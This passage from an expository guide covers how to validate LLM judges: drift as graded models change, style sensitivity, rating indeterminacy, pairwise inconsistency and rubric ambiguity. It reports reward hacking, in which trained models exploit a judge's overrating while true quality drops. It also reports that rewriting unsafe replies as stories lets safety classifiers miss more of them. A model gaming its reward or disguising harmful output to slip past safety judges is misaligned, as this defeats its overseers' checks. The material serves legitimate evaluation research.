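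Acc_e(J_t) = skill_t + ease_e − loss_te

The loss is zero on the diagonal of the table, where each judge is tested on the kind of answers it was trained on. Subtracting within a column removes the easiness, since both judges face the same pairs. Subtracting one column's result from the other's removes the skill, since each judge appears in both columns. This leaves the sum of the weak-trained judge's loss on strong answers and the strong-trained judge's loss on weak answers, which is 6.63 points, an average of about 3.3 each.

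The calculation doesn't show how the total divides between the two directions. If it divides evenly, the mismatch explains the whole 3.20-point fall. The two trained judges averaged 67.4% on weak answers and 67.5% on strong ones, so the strong answers were no harder for them overall.

In terms of the five measures, the interaction is RefreshAdvantage minus BackCompatibility. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, its 95% interval is about 3.0 to 10.3 points if the four scores are treated as independent. The two judges graded the same pairs, which would probably narrow the interval, but several pairs may share a question, which would widen it.

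The next table gives the same calculation for all nine judges on DeepScaleR, using the raw scores that Singh and colleagues published.

| Base model | Training | Untrained model's change | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −3.03 | −4.15 | 0.30 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −3.03 | −5.47 | 6.97 | 6.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.03 | −3.18 | 3.98 | 4.85 |
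| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.67 | −4.02 | 1.99 | 5.30 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −4.67 | −1.55 | 4.29 | 3.55 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −4.67 | −3.46 | 7.60 | 5.50 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | −2.72 | −0.92 | 1.13 | 2.77 |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | −2.72 | −3.20 | 4.37 | 6.63 |
| Mistral 24B | Both | −2.72 | −6.20 | 5.93 | 8.82 |

The interaction is positive in every row, so there is a mismatch even where FutureProof is small. Four of the nine trained judges fell by less than the untrained base models they were built from.

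FutureProof also does not reliably predict whether retraining will help. Llama with SFT lost 4.15 points on stronger models' answers and recovered only 0.30 after retraining, while Ministral with DPO lost just 1.55 but gained 4.29 after retraining.

On MMLU-Pro, the interaction for Mistral 24B with DPO was 1.61 points. The margin of error is about 3.9 points, so the result is compatible with no mismatch.

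The full calculation requires training a second judge on the new model's answers, which is a lot of work if the only purpose is to diagnose the first one. Running the base model, without fine-tuning, on both slices is an easier first check. If its performance drops as much as the fine-tuned judge's, harder items could explain the drop, and the team should run a small retraining trial before a full one.

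### What the shelf-life study leaves out

The judges were small, open models, and the best reached only 71% consistent accuracy on new questions. A frontier model with a good prompt might lose much less accuracy, or lose it for other reasons. The tasks all had a verifiable answer, so the results provide little evidence about judging open-ended advice.

Each pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so Singh and colleagues dropped every question that a model always got right or always got wrong in 20 attempts. On DeepScaleR this left 36% of the questions for Gemma 2 9B and 47% for Llama 3.3 70B. The remaining questions are of medium difficulty for the model that answered them. This leaves out the errors that a strong model makes every time, which are among the most important for a deployed judge to catch.

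Every pair also contained exactly one correct answer, so the study can't show whether a judge would accept a wrong answer that it read alone. A company screening individual replies would want to know this.

Finally, the strong models were both newer and more capable than the weak ones. The interaction removes the effect of anything that made their answers harder for both judges, but it doesn't show whether the mismatch came from style, methods or kinds of mistake. It also doesn't address a judge that is too weak to check the answer at all, a problem that fresh training examples may not fix.

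### Changing the style and keeping the content

A harmful reply stays harmful when rewritten as a story, so it is simple to test whether style affects a safety judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 50 unsafe and 50 safe replies as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. A human annotator then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched on at least 99% of items in each style.

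The four judges were fine-tuned open models that mark a reply as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe replies that each judge marked as safe, which is one minus its specificity.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

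The largest change was on stories, where the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 unsafe replies instead of 6, a rise of 24 points. At most 6 verdicts can have turned from wrong to right, so McNemar's statistic is at least (18 − 6)² / 24 = 6.0, above the 3.84 needed for significance. WildGuard's rise from one miss to six is too small to be significant.

Much of the change looks like a general shift towards calling replies safe. The three judges that missed more unsafe stories also raised fewer false alarms on safe ones. The HarmBench classifier's overall accuracy fell moderately, from 83% to 75%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would overlook a tripling of the missed violations. Llama Guard's false alarms instead rose from 12% to 18%. Testers therefore need to measure the effect of a story format for each judge, and separately for safe and unsafe replies.

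### Style tests on prompted frontier judges

Li, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on seven prompted judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026). They built 2,092 pairs, each with a correct answer and a version of it containing one planted error. GPT-4o then made two variants of every pair. In the polished variant, it rewrote both answers in a more formal tone and kept their length within 20% of the original. In the padded variant, it doubled the length of the wrong answer and left the correct one unchanged.

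Rewriting answers in a different style is safe only for some datasets. Li and colleagues accept it where both answers come from the same source model and the label is objective. If the label records which answer people preferred, the original style may have influenced their votes, and polishing the losing answer could change which one they would prefer. MT-Bench labels are preference votes, so they are a bad basis for testing how a judge handles style changes.

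A judge passes an item only if it picks the correct answer in both the plain and the altered version. On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most of the study's measures, so Li and colleagues also reported results on 245 harder pairs.

| Judge | Right on plain and polished | Right on plain and padded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 70.6% |
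| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Li and colleagues picked the 245 pairs because at least one of these seven judges had got them wrong, so the selection lowers scores most for the judges that made the most mistakes. A judge can also score low because it was already wrong on the plain version, so GPT-4o mini's 15.9% may have little to do with polish.

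Llama must have been right on at least 73.9% of the plain pairs, but it was right on both the plain and padded versions of only 32.2%. If the two columns cover the same pairs in the same order, padding the wrong answer overturned a correct verdict on at least 41.7% of the pairs. The same subtraction gives at least 16.3% for GPT-4o and nothing measurable for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even Llama's 73.9% may overstate its ability as a judge. The correct answer was Answer A in every pair, so a habit of choosing the first answer would raise the style score. Llama picked the correct answer in both presentation orders only 34.7% of the time.

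Length doesn't bias all judges in the same direction either. *Judging the Judges* found that when one answer had extra filler, the Gemini and Llama judges preferred the longer version, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). A team that corrects for length bias would have to recalculate the correction if it switched judges.

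### Checking prompted judges on newer models

Recent checks of prompted judges on outputs from new models are smaller and less controlled than the shelf-life study, but closer to what most teams can manage. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models set up risk predictions, rechecked its judge after adding five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Before any of the judge's verdicts were available, the researchers chose 105 responses, one for each combination of five models, three subject areas and seven prompt conditions. A second sample added nine responses per model. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 partway through, they labelled another 21 responses instead of assuming that the earlier check still applied.

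The judge's agreement with the researchers' labels stayed high on whether the response had modelled the right outcome, but varied between samples on what the response claimed about that outcome and on whether it reported its assumptions.

The design is good, but 21 responses per model can reveal only a large failure. If the judge matched 19 of 21 labels, the 95% interval for its agreement would run from about 71% to 97%.

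*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests models on little-known facts, reports its judge's agreement with human annotators separately for each graded model. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the annotators on 90.1% to 93.4% of responses from four frontier models, with kappa between 0.82 and 0.88. For all four, it counted slightly more answers as complete than the annotators did, by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, and the gap was largest for its own answers. The differences are too small to establish self-preference, but they would matter on a leaderboard where two models are a point apart.

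Even agreement across four current models doesn't show that the judge would do equally well on the next one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of fine-tuned safety judges depended on which model had written the output, although its human labels covered only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful.

### When the graded model is still in training

When a judge supplies the reward in training, the outputs it grades drift at every step, because training on the judge's scores changes the model. The model may learn to produce more of the kinds of answer that the judge overrates, a failure known as reward hacking.

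*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured this directly by comparing the reward with an answer key for all 25,600 answers in each training run. Its judge gives a probability that an answer is correct. The average gap between that probability and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional way of reading a probability from the same base model. The average reward never exceeded the graded model's true accuracy, and answers grew longer without receiving higher rewards. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a graded model with only 1.7 billion parameters and tasks with an answer key.

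Without an answer key, the result depended heavily on the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), graded models reached almost the highest possible reward whether or not their judge reasoned before its verdict. But when a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the same models, those trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking, while those trained with reasoning judges had improved by the larger judge's standard. The training reward alone couldn't have revealed the hacking, because it was similar in both cases.

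The larger judge may make some of the same mistakes as the smaller ones, so its approval is weaker evidence than human labels would be. Someone running such training can check whether the gap between reward and quality is widening by having people label random samples of the graded model's answers at several points.

### Retraining, continual training and new prompts

RefreshAdvantage measures a benefit of 0.3 to 7.6 points on DeepScaleR from training a new judge from scratch. This requires a full training run and a large set of labelled answers from the new models.

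Continual training starts from the existing judge and needs fewer steps than training a new one. After training DPO judges on weak answers, Singh and colleagues trained them for about 1,000 more steps on strong ones, compared with 2,800 steps for a judge trained from scratch. The table shows accuracy on strong answers to unseen DeepScaleR questions.

| Base model | Weak-trained judge | After further training on strong answers | Strong-trained from scratch |
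|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The paper says that the remaining advantage of training from scratch approaches zero for Ministral and Mistral, but the gaps in the raw scores are 4.3 and 3.7 points. Continual training closed about half the gap for Llama, a sixth of it for Mistral and none of it for Ministral.

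FutureProof makes the method look better than it is. For Mistral 24B, the FutureProof score improved from −3.20 to −0.75, but mostly because accuracy on weak answers fell from 68.6% to 66.8%. A measure defined as a gap between two accuracies can improve because the baseline gets worse, so testers should always report both accuracies with it.

The method is also sensitive to a DPO parameter that, at high values, keeps the judge close to its starting point. These results use a high value. With a lower one, Mistral 24B dropped to 62.4% on strong answers, below where it had started. Singh and colleagues didn't train a judge on a mix of weak and strong answers from the beginning, which would be the obvious next comparison.

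In reward-based training, the judge can be updated alongside the graded model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that scores a group of the graded model's latest answers, discards the ambiguous ones and trains on the rest, sorted into better and worse. This keeps the reward model trained on current answers without new human labels. But because the reward model's own scores determine the sorting, a consistent error could survive the update or even grow, so outside labels are still needed as a check.

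A team can update a prompted judge by revising its prompt instead of retraining it. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 on 500-turn streams of shop conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low ratings. An automatic process revised the prompt at six scheduled points, and the researchers compared this with keeping the original prompt throughout.

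One method had a stronger model write twelve new rubrics from recent human ratings and kept the best one, or the existing rubric if none beat it. In the streams the paper analyses most closely, the medium-sized version of this method cut GPT-5.4 nano's average error by 58% before the change. Immediately after the change, the revised prompt was 12% worse than the original. By the end of the stream, after two more revisions, it was 25% better than the original.

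The published figures imply that the original prompt's error fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6 points on the five-point scale after the change, so the new conversations were easier for it. Kleinkop and colleagues think the revised prompt probably did worse because it had become too specialised, but they note that they haven't proved this. The same thing happened in milder form with the other methods. All twelve combinations of method and judge lost some of their advantage over the original prompt right after the change. All were ahead of it by the end, though most stayed below their earlier peak.

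Faster revision reduced the error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47. Instead of following the fixed schedule, the process revised the rubric whenever the average error over 20 rated turns reached 0.4 points. However, it received an accurate human rating immediately after every turn. A company that labels a few dozen replies a month would detect the change much later and have far fewer examples from which to write a better prompt.

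## Testing a judge when the criteria allow more than one answer

Frequent human ratings help a company check its judge only if the raters agree on what the criteria mean. Suppose the company with the support chatbot asks ten people whether a reply is rude. Six say yes and four say no, and the judge labels the reply not rude. The judge may have missed something in the reply, or it may have applied the same definition of "rude" as the four. Measuring accuracy against the majority label counts both cases as errors.

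### Four causes of a split vote

| Cause | Example | What a rater does on a second, careful look | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criterion | "As I already explained, the button is at the top" is near the edge of "rude" | Accepts both answers | Define the boundary, or record both answers |
| Missing context | "Nice try" could be banter or an insult, depending on earlier messages | Asks to see the conversation | Show the earlier messages |
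| Real disagreement | One rater thinks correcting a customer's grammar is always rude, another that it never is | Repeats the same answer | Report the split, or decide whose view counts |
| Careless rating | A rater skims the reply and misses an insult in the last line | Changes the answer | Attention checks and repeat ratings |

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) uses the term "indeterminacy" for cases where an instruction has no single correct response. It attributes these cases to vagueness (a poorly defined concept) and ambiguity (too little context). *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) instead calls a term ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Choosing one meaning still leaves the term vague, because it may be unclear whether a particular remark causes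 emotional harm.

A majority label doesn't show why raters disagreed. A six-to-four vote produces the label "rude" whether the four dissenting raters were careless, firmly disagreed or would have accepted either answer. Keeping the full 6–4 split doesn't show the reason either, since any of these causes can produce it.

### Forced choice and response sets

The tester has to ask raters whether they would have accepted another answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting ratings. A rater picks exactly one option under forced choice, but marks every option that could reasonably apply when giving a response set. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both.

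Guerdan and colleagues connect the two formats with one equation:

O = F(Eθ*)

- θ* (theta) lists the share of raters who would hold each response set after reading the item carefully.
- E is the error matrix. It gives the probability that a rater who would hold one response set on careful reading reports another one. If nobody makes mistakes, E changes nothing.
- F is the forced-choice matrix. For each response set, it gives the probability that a rater picks each option when allowed only one.
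- O lists the share of raters who pick each option under forced choice. Most validation sets record only this, or just the most common option.

All four can vary from item to item. The judge has its own versions of them, which a tester can estimate by running the judge many times on the same item. Real disagreement among raters appears in θ* as a split between "only yes" and "only no". Vagueness and missing context put raters in the "both" group, and carelessness is counted in E.

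Suppose that humans and judge read a comment in exactly the same way and make no errors, but resolve doubtful cases differently.

| Response set | Share of readings | Humans pick | Judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 20% | Toxic | Toxic |
| Only "not toxic" | 40% | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Both | 40% | Not toxic | Toxic |

With the options in the order toxic, not toxic, the equation gives

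O for humans = [1 0 0; 0 1 1] × (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) = (0.2, 0.8)

O for the judge = [1 0 1; 0 1 0] × (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) = (0.6, 0.4)

The human majority label is "not toxic" and the judge's is "toxic". Standard validation would record an error, although the readings are identical.

Multi-label aggregation avoids this problem by counting how many response sets include each option:

Ω = Λ(Eθ*)

The matrix Λ (lambda) has a 1 wherever a response set contains an option and a 0 elsewhere. For both the humans and the judge, "toxic" gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and "not toxic" gets 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The two values sum to more than 1 because raters who accept both options count twice. Guerdan and colleagues measure agreement by adding up the squared differences between the human and judge values of Ω and averaging over all items. Here the result is zero, meaning perfect agreement.

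Forced choice can also make a bad judge look good. A second judge might accept only "toxic" in 20% of runs and only "not toxic" in the other 80%. Its forced-choice shares would be (0.2, 0.8), the same as the humans'. But it accepts "toxic" in only 20% of runs, while humans accept it in 60% of readings, so its squared error is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. A tester using forced choice would prefer this judge to the first one, even when comparing full vote shares instead of majority labels.

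More forced-choice votes wouldn't solve the problem. If 20% of people pick "toxic", the share who find that answer reasonable could be anything from 20% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater errors, forced-choice votes reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has an option for every response set. A yes-or-no task needs a third option, such as "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, some people will choose "maybe" because they are tired or haven't read the item properly.

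Careless ratings can also go unnoticed. Suppose one in ten of the people who would accept both options overlooks the toxic reading. The share of response sets that include "toxic" falls from 0.60 to 0.56, but the human forced-choice shares stay at (0.2, 0.8), because these people would have picked "not toxic" anyway. A tester who collects response sets only once can't tell this kind of error from a real opinion, so some raters should rate the same items again.

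### Content filtering and prevalence estimation

A company that blocks toxic replies needs a yes-or-no decision for each one. In the framework of Guerdan and colleagues, the person using the judge sets a threshold τ (tau), and a reply counts as toxic if the share of response sets that include "toxic" is at least τ. The comment in the example has a share of 0.6, so it counts as toxic when τ is 0.5 but not when τ is 0.7. A service for children might choose a low threshold and a forum for political debate a high one. Under forced choice, each rater settles the doubtful cases in a way that nobody else knows.

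Guerdan and colleagues evaluate judges on two uses. In content filtering, they measure decision consistency, the share of items on which the judge's and humans' ratings lead to the same decision to show or suppress. In prevalence estimation, which estimates how common a property is, they measure the share of items that the judge counts as positive minus the share that humans do.

A judge can estimate prevalence accurately and still misclassify individual replies. Suppose that human raters mark 20 of 100 replies as toxic and the judge also marks 20, but only 12 replies are marked by both. The judge's estimate of prevalence is correct, but its decision consistency is 84%, and it lets through 8 of the 20 replies that the company wanted to block.

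### What the experiments found

In the final version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In the worst case, the judge chosen by standard forced-choice validation performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. In an example from their software's documentation, o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under forced choice.

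These figures do not come from real human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced-choice ratings. The researchers could collect both formats from the models, with ten runs per item, but they had to simulate the human response sets. They did this with a parameter β (beta), the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For a yes-or-no task,

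share accepting "toxic" = share picking "toxic" + β × share picking "not toxic"

In the worked example, 80% of people pick "not toxic" and half of them would also accept "toxic", so β is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The researchers varied the human β over the range they had found in the models. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how much could go wrong if people's β values lie in that range, rather than a measurement of how people actually behave.

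The simulation also used the same β for every item in a task, which can't be right for the clearest items. If β is 0.3 and every rater calls a reply "not toxic", the formula still implies that 30% of them would accept "toxic". A company with a threshold of 0.25 would then block every reply, including "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday". β is probably close to zero for clear items and higher for borderline ones, so the simulation probably adds too much doubt to the former and too little to the latter.

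Response sets were also likely to win because the two measures of success, decision consistency and the error in prevalence, come from the same multi-label values that the response-set method compares. The size of the loss under forced choice is more informative, and so is the evidence that models resolve doubtful cases very differently. An earlier draft, which covered eight models, gives β values from 0.1 to 0.53 across models judging the fluency of summaries.

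The draft also shows that standard validation sometimes works. On a task that asked whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the judge by Cohen's kappa gave the most accurate prevalence estimate. On fluency, however, a forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The best forced-choice measure was a version of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of vote shares departs from another. It did nearly as well as response sets until the human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Measures based on majority labels did worse even when β was small.

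Teams that already have forced-choice labels don't need to start again. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 ratings collected in both formats were enough to estimate F, and that judges selected with this estimate performed almost as well as those selected with complete response sets. The best fallback for teams that can't collect even these ratings is evidently not settled, since the draft recommends Kullback–Leibler divergence and the later software documentation recommends a related measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence.

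Response sets may take less effort than forced choice on yes-or-no questions, because raters don't have to pick one answer for borderline items, but they probably take more effort when there are many options.

### Testing several readings of one rubric

Response sets show where people see more than one acceptable answer. The tester can find out whether this affects a decision by writing out the competing readings of the rubric and running the judge with each one. Suppose the support company's rubric asks whether a reply "resolves the customer's problem".

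1. Draw a random sample of about 100 replies. Have several people rate each one, first by choosing a single answer and then by marking every answer they consider reasonable. If they mark both, ask what would settle the matter. "I'd need to see the order history" points to missing context, and "it depends what you mean by resolve" to a vague criterion.
2. Run the judge about ten times on the same replies in both formats, and compare its response sets with the human ones.
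3. Use the raters' comments to write two or three readings that an expert would defend. Here, a reply could resolve the problem if it gives correct instructions (reading A), if the customer won't need to write again (reading B), or if it either solves the problem or passes it to the right department (reading C).
4. Have experts label some of the replies under each reading.
5. Run the judge on the full test set with the original rubric, with each reading, with a paraphrase of the original rubric, and with the original rubric again.
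6. Compare individual verdicts and the ranking of the graded models across these runs.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Rubric | Old chatbot accepted | New chatbot accepted | Verdicts that differ from the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 84% | – |
| Original, run again | 80% | 85% | 3% |
| Original, paraphrased | 81% | 84% | 4% |
| Reading A | 82% | 88% | 7% |
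| Reading B | 71% | 65% | 18% |
| Reading C | 88% | 90% | 9% |

The repeat and the paraphrase show how much verdicts change when the meaning stays the same. Reading B changes far more verdicts and reverses the ranking of the two chatbots. The new version gives better instructions but leaves more customers needing to write again. Before the company releases it, someone has to decide which matters more, and making the judge more accurate wouldn't settle that.

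With more than two graded models, the tester can calculate the rank correlation between each pair of readings of the criteria and report each model's highest and lowest rank. A model that ranks first under every reading is a safe choice, even if its exact score is uncertain.

The expert labels from step 4 show whether stable verdicts across readings are a problem. If experts change their labels on 30% of replies between readings A and B but the judge changes only 5% of its verdicts, the judge is probably ignoring the rubric. The labels also help to explain low agreement. If a judge matches 90% of the expert labels under each precise reading but only 75% of the majority labels under the original rubric, it can apply clear criteria, so rewording the rubric is likely to help more than replacing the judge.

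The sample size limits how precisely the response sets can estimate β. Suppose 60 of the people in the sample choose "no" and 18 of them would also accept "yes". The estimate of β is 0.30, with a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.42 if the ratings are independent. If a quarter of raters pick "yes" for some reply, the estimated share who would accept "yes" is then between 39% and 56%, so the company couldn't tell whether the reply falls above or below a threshold of 0.5.

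Decisions about single items are also unreliable with few raters. If 60% of people would accept "yes" and the company asks five of them, there is a 32% chance that only a minority will accept it. Averages over many items are more dependable. Random noise in the human ratings doesn't favour any judge, because it adds the same expected amount to every judge's squared error.

Systematic mistakes are more harmful. The documentation by Guerdan and colleagues suggests that even hurried response sets are good enough to select a judge, but in the draft's analysis this holds only if human errors don't move the ratings towards the worse judge. For example, if most raters don't recognise a regional slur, a judge that also misses it will look better than one that catches it.

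Methods that use human labels to correct a judge's scores require one true label per item, so the team has to choose one interpretation of the criteria before using these methods.

### Preferences that shift from pair to pair

A pairwise judge can also change how it interprets the criteria on its own, from one comparison to the next. With no fixed standard, it might prefer answer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is shorter, and C to A because C is friendlier. Each verdict has a sensible reason, but together they don't form a ranking. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this situational preference in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*.

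Sage is a test for LLM judges that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and may declare a tie. In the easy set, the six answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are closer in quality. The hard set resembles a common situation in training, where a judge chooses between several outputs of the same model.

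Sage has two measures. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the verdict fails to reverse when the two answers swap places. Total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The second measure can detect cycles such as the one above, which the first can't.

Even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. Across all judges, inconsistency was about three times as high on the hard set as on the easy one. When Feng and colleagues had judges write their own rubric, instability dropped by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%. Panels of judges reduced inconsistency by up to 15%, while more reasoning helped only a little.

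The rubric result supports the idea of situational preference but suggests that it explains only part of the inconsistency. A judge that was inconsistent on 25% of pairs would still be inconsistent on about 21% after a 16.1% reduction. Some of the remainder may come from position bias or random variation, which a rubric doesn't necessarily remove.

The two measures also overlap, because any pair that fails the order test contradicts every possible ranking and so needs at least one changed verdict. Human raters had an instability of 0.332 on complex tasks, or about 5 of 15 pairs, and needed 6.5 changes on average. At least 5 of those changes therefore come from pairs that failed the order test, which leaves about 1.5 for cycles and everything else. Someone looking for situational preference should subtract the changes due to failed order tests before comparing judges.

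Feng and colleagues take the human results as a sign that human labels may not be a reliable gold standard. The results do show that one quick human verdict on two similar answers is weak evidence. In a separate timing study, researchers with graduate-level training averaged 10.4 minutes per pair on the hard set. But consistency can't replace labels, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score on Sage. Across 13 models, the Sage measures had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with accuracy on benchmarks with known labels. This may be because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate, so making a particular judge more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

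A rubric that the judge writes for itself makes its verdicts more consistent by fixing one interpretation of the task, but the company may have wanted a different one. A tester should therefore read these rubrics and include their interpretations among those being compared.

### Overall verdicts that rubric scores don't explain

Many rubrics ask for a score on each of several criteria and then an overall verdict, which should follow from the scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. Four judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

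The researchers used regression to predict the overall verdict o from the five scores. Their measure, schematic adherence, is the share of the variance in the overall verdicts that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

Here ô is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. They fitted a simple weighted sum and a more flexible version that allows curved relationships and interactions between criteria, and kept the better result.

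| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

A judge with 90% unexplained variance is of little use to a team that wants to know why one answer beat another. But the figures probably overstate how far the judges departed from their instructions. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion matters in the domain at hand. A judge that puts more weight on correctness for a maths question and on style for a poem is following the prompt, but a regression with the same weights for all questions counts some of this variation as unexplained. Feuer and colleagues also recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract a verdict,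 which could raise the unexplained share for judges that often broke the required format. The judges are old and fairly weak by current standards, and the study covers only one benchmark.

Low unexplained variance doesn't prove that a judge is good either. A judge could form a general impression and then score every criterion to match, which would make its overall verdict easy to predict. The study found some evidence of this, with rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. Some correlation is natural because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, but conciseness and completeness often conflict.

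A tester can distinguish between the two explanations by changing one quality of an answer at a time. For example, repeating a paragraph in an otherwise unchanged answer should lower its conciseness score but not its correctness score. If all five scores fall together, the judge isn't scoring the five criteria separately.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses, the share of variance explained by the five criteria rose to 99.8%. They argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. Part of the increase may be legitimate, because combining hundreds of verdicts cancels out random errors. But it doesn't cancel out a consistent preference for something that isn't in the rubric, such as a confident tone. A judge that uses the wrong criteria can therefore still produce a stable leaderboard, so testers have to check individual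 verdicts to detect the problem.

Their main advice is to write tighter objectives, check whether the criteria really measure different things, and report the uncertainty.

### Ambiguity collapse and the cost of a tighter rubric

Gur-Arieh and colleagues see a deeper problem than inconsistency. They call it ambiguity collapse when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the discussion through which people would normally decide. After a new law prohibited library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find them. People would disagree about whether some passages in the Bible count, but a yes or no from the model makes the book look like a clear case.

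The argument applies to judges when a rubric contains a contested word such as "harmful" or "qualified". The judge has to return one score, so it applies one meaning, usually without mentioning the others. The user assumes the score reflects only the rubric, but it also depends on a value judgement that nobody at the company made or approved.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people also choose one meaning all the time, and that a model often has to do so to be useful. But they point to three differences. One model can apply the same choice to an enormous number of cases. People may treat a model's confident answer as final, when they would have argued with a colleague. And when courts or medical bodies settle the meaning of a term, they usually give reasons and allow appeals. The last difference seems the most important for LLM judges, because a benchmark score rarely comes with a way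 to dispute how the judge interpreted the criteria.

One response to ambiguous criteria is to write a tighter rubric. In work discussed by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, He and colleagues had a panel of separately trained models apply the principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about whether a response benefited humanity. He and colleagues proposed refining such rules until the disagreement disappears, or restricting how models may interpret them.

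Gur-Arieh and colleagues answer that the disagreement is informative, because reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity. If every model gave the same answer, that answer would still depend on a choice between moral views, but the choice would be harder to notice. This is a good reason not to treat agreement between judges as evidence that a criterion is clear.

It is a weaker argument against tightening itself. When a person writes and publishes the definition, others know who made the choice and can object to it, which is much of what Gur-Arieh and colleagues find missing. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot is usually better off with an explicit definition than with whatever meaning the judge happens to apply.

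Tightening the criteria still has drawbacks. If the company defines "rude" as "contains an insult", its judge will probably agree with human raters more often, but it will miss condescending replies that contain no insult. A report that still calls the score "rudeness" would then mislead its readers. Once the company has two years of scores, changing the definition would break the comparison with earlier results, so a hasty choice tends to stay. A precise definition can also end a useful compromise. The sales and legal departments may both be happy with "appropriate" until someone defines it and they discover that they wanted different things. Guerdan and colleagues also note that extra context and clearer definitions rarely remove all the vagueness from concepts such as helpfulness.

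The company can also tighten the criteria without narrowing the concept. It can add the third option that makes a yes-or-no task fully specified, and instruct raters and the judge to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. People can then read and discuss the borderline replies as a group. The chatbot still has to send or withhold each of these replies, so someone at the company has to set a rule for them, but customers and colleagues can see that rule and argue about it.

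## Testing a judge on long inputs

A clear rule for borderline replies only helps if the judge finds the passage it applies to. That is easy in a two-sentence reply, but the same company may also want to grade a 30-page troubleshooting guide, a short answer based on a long product manual, or the log of an agent that took 200 steps to process a refund. All three involve long inputs, but the judge needs different abilities to grade them.

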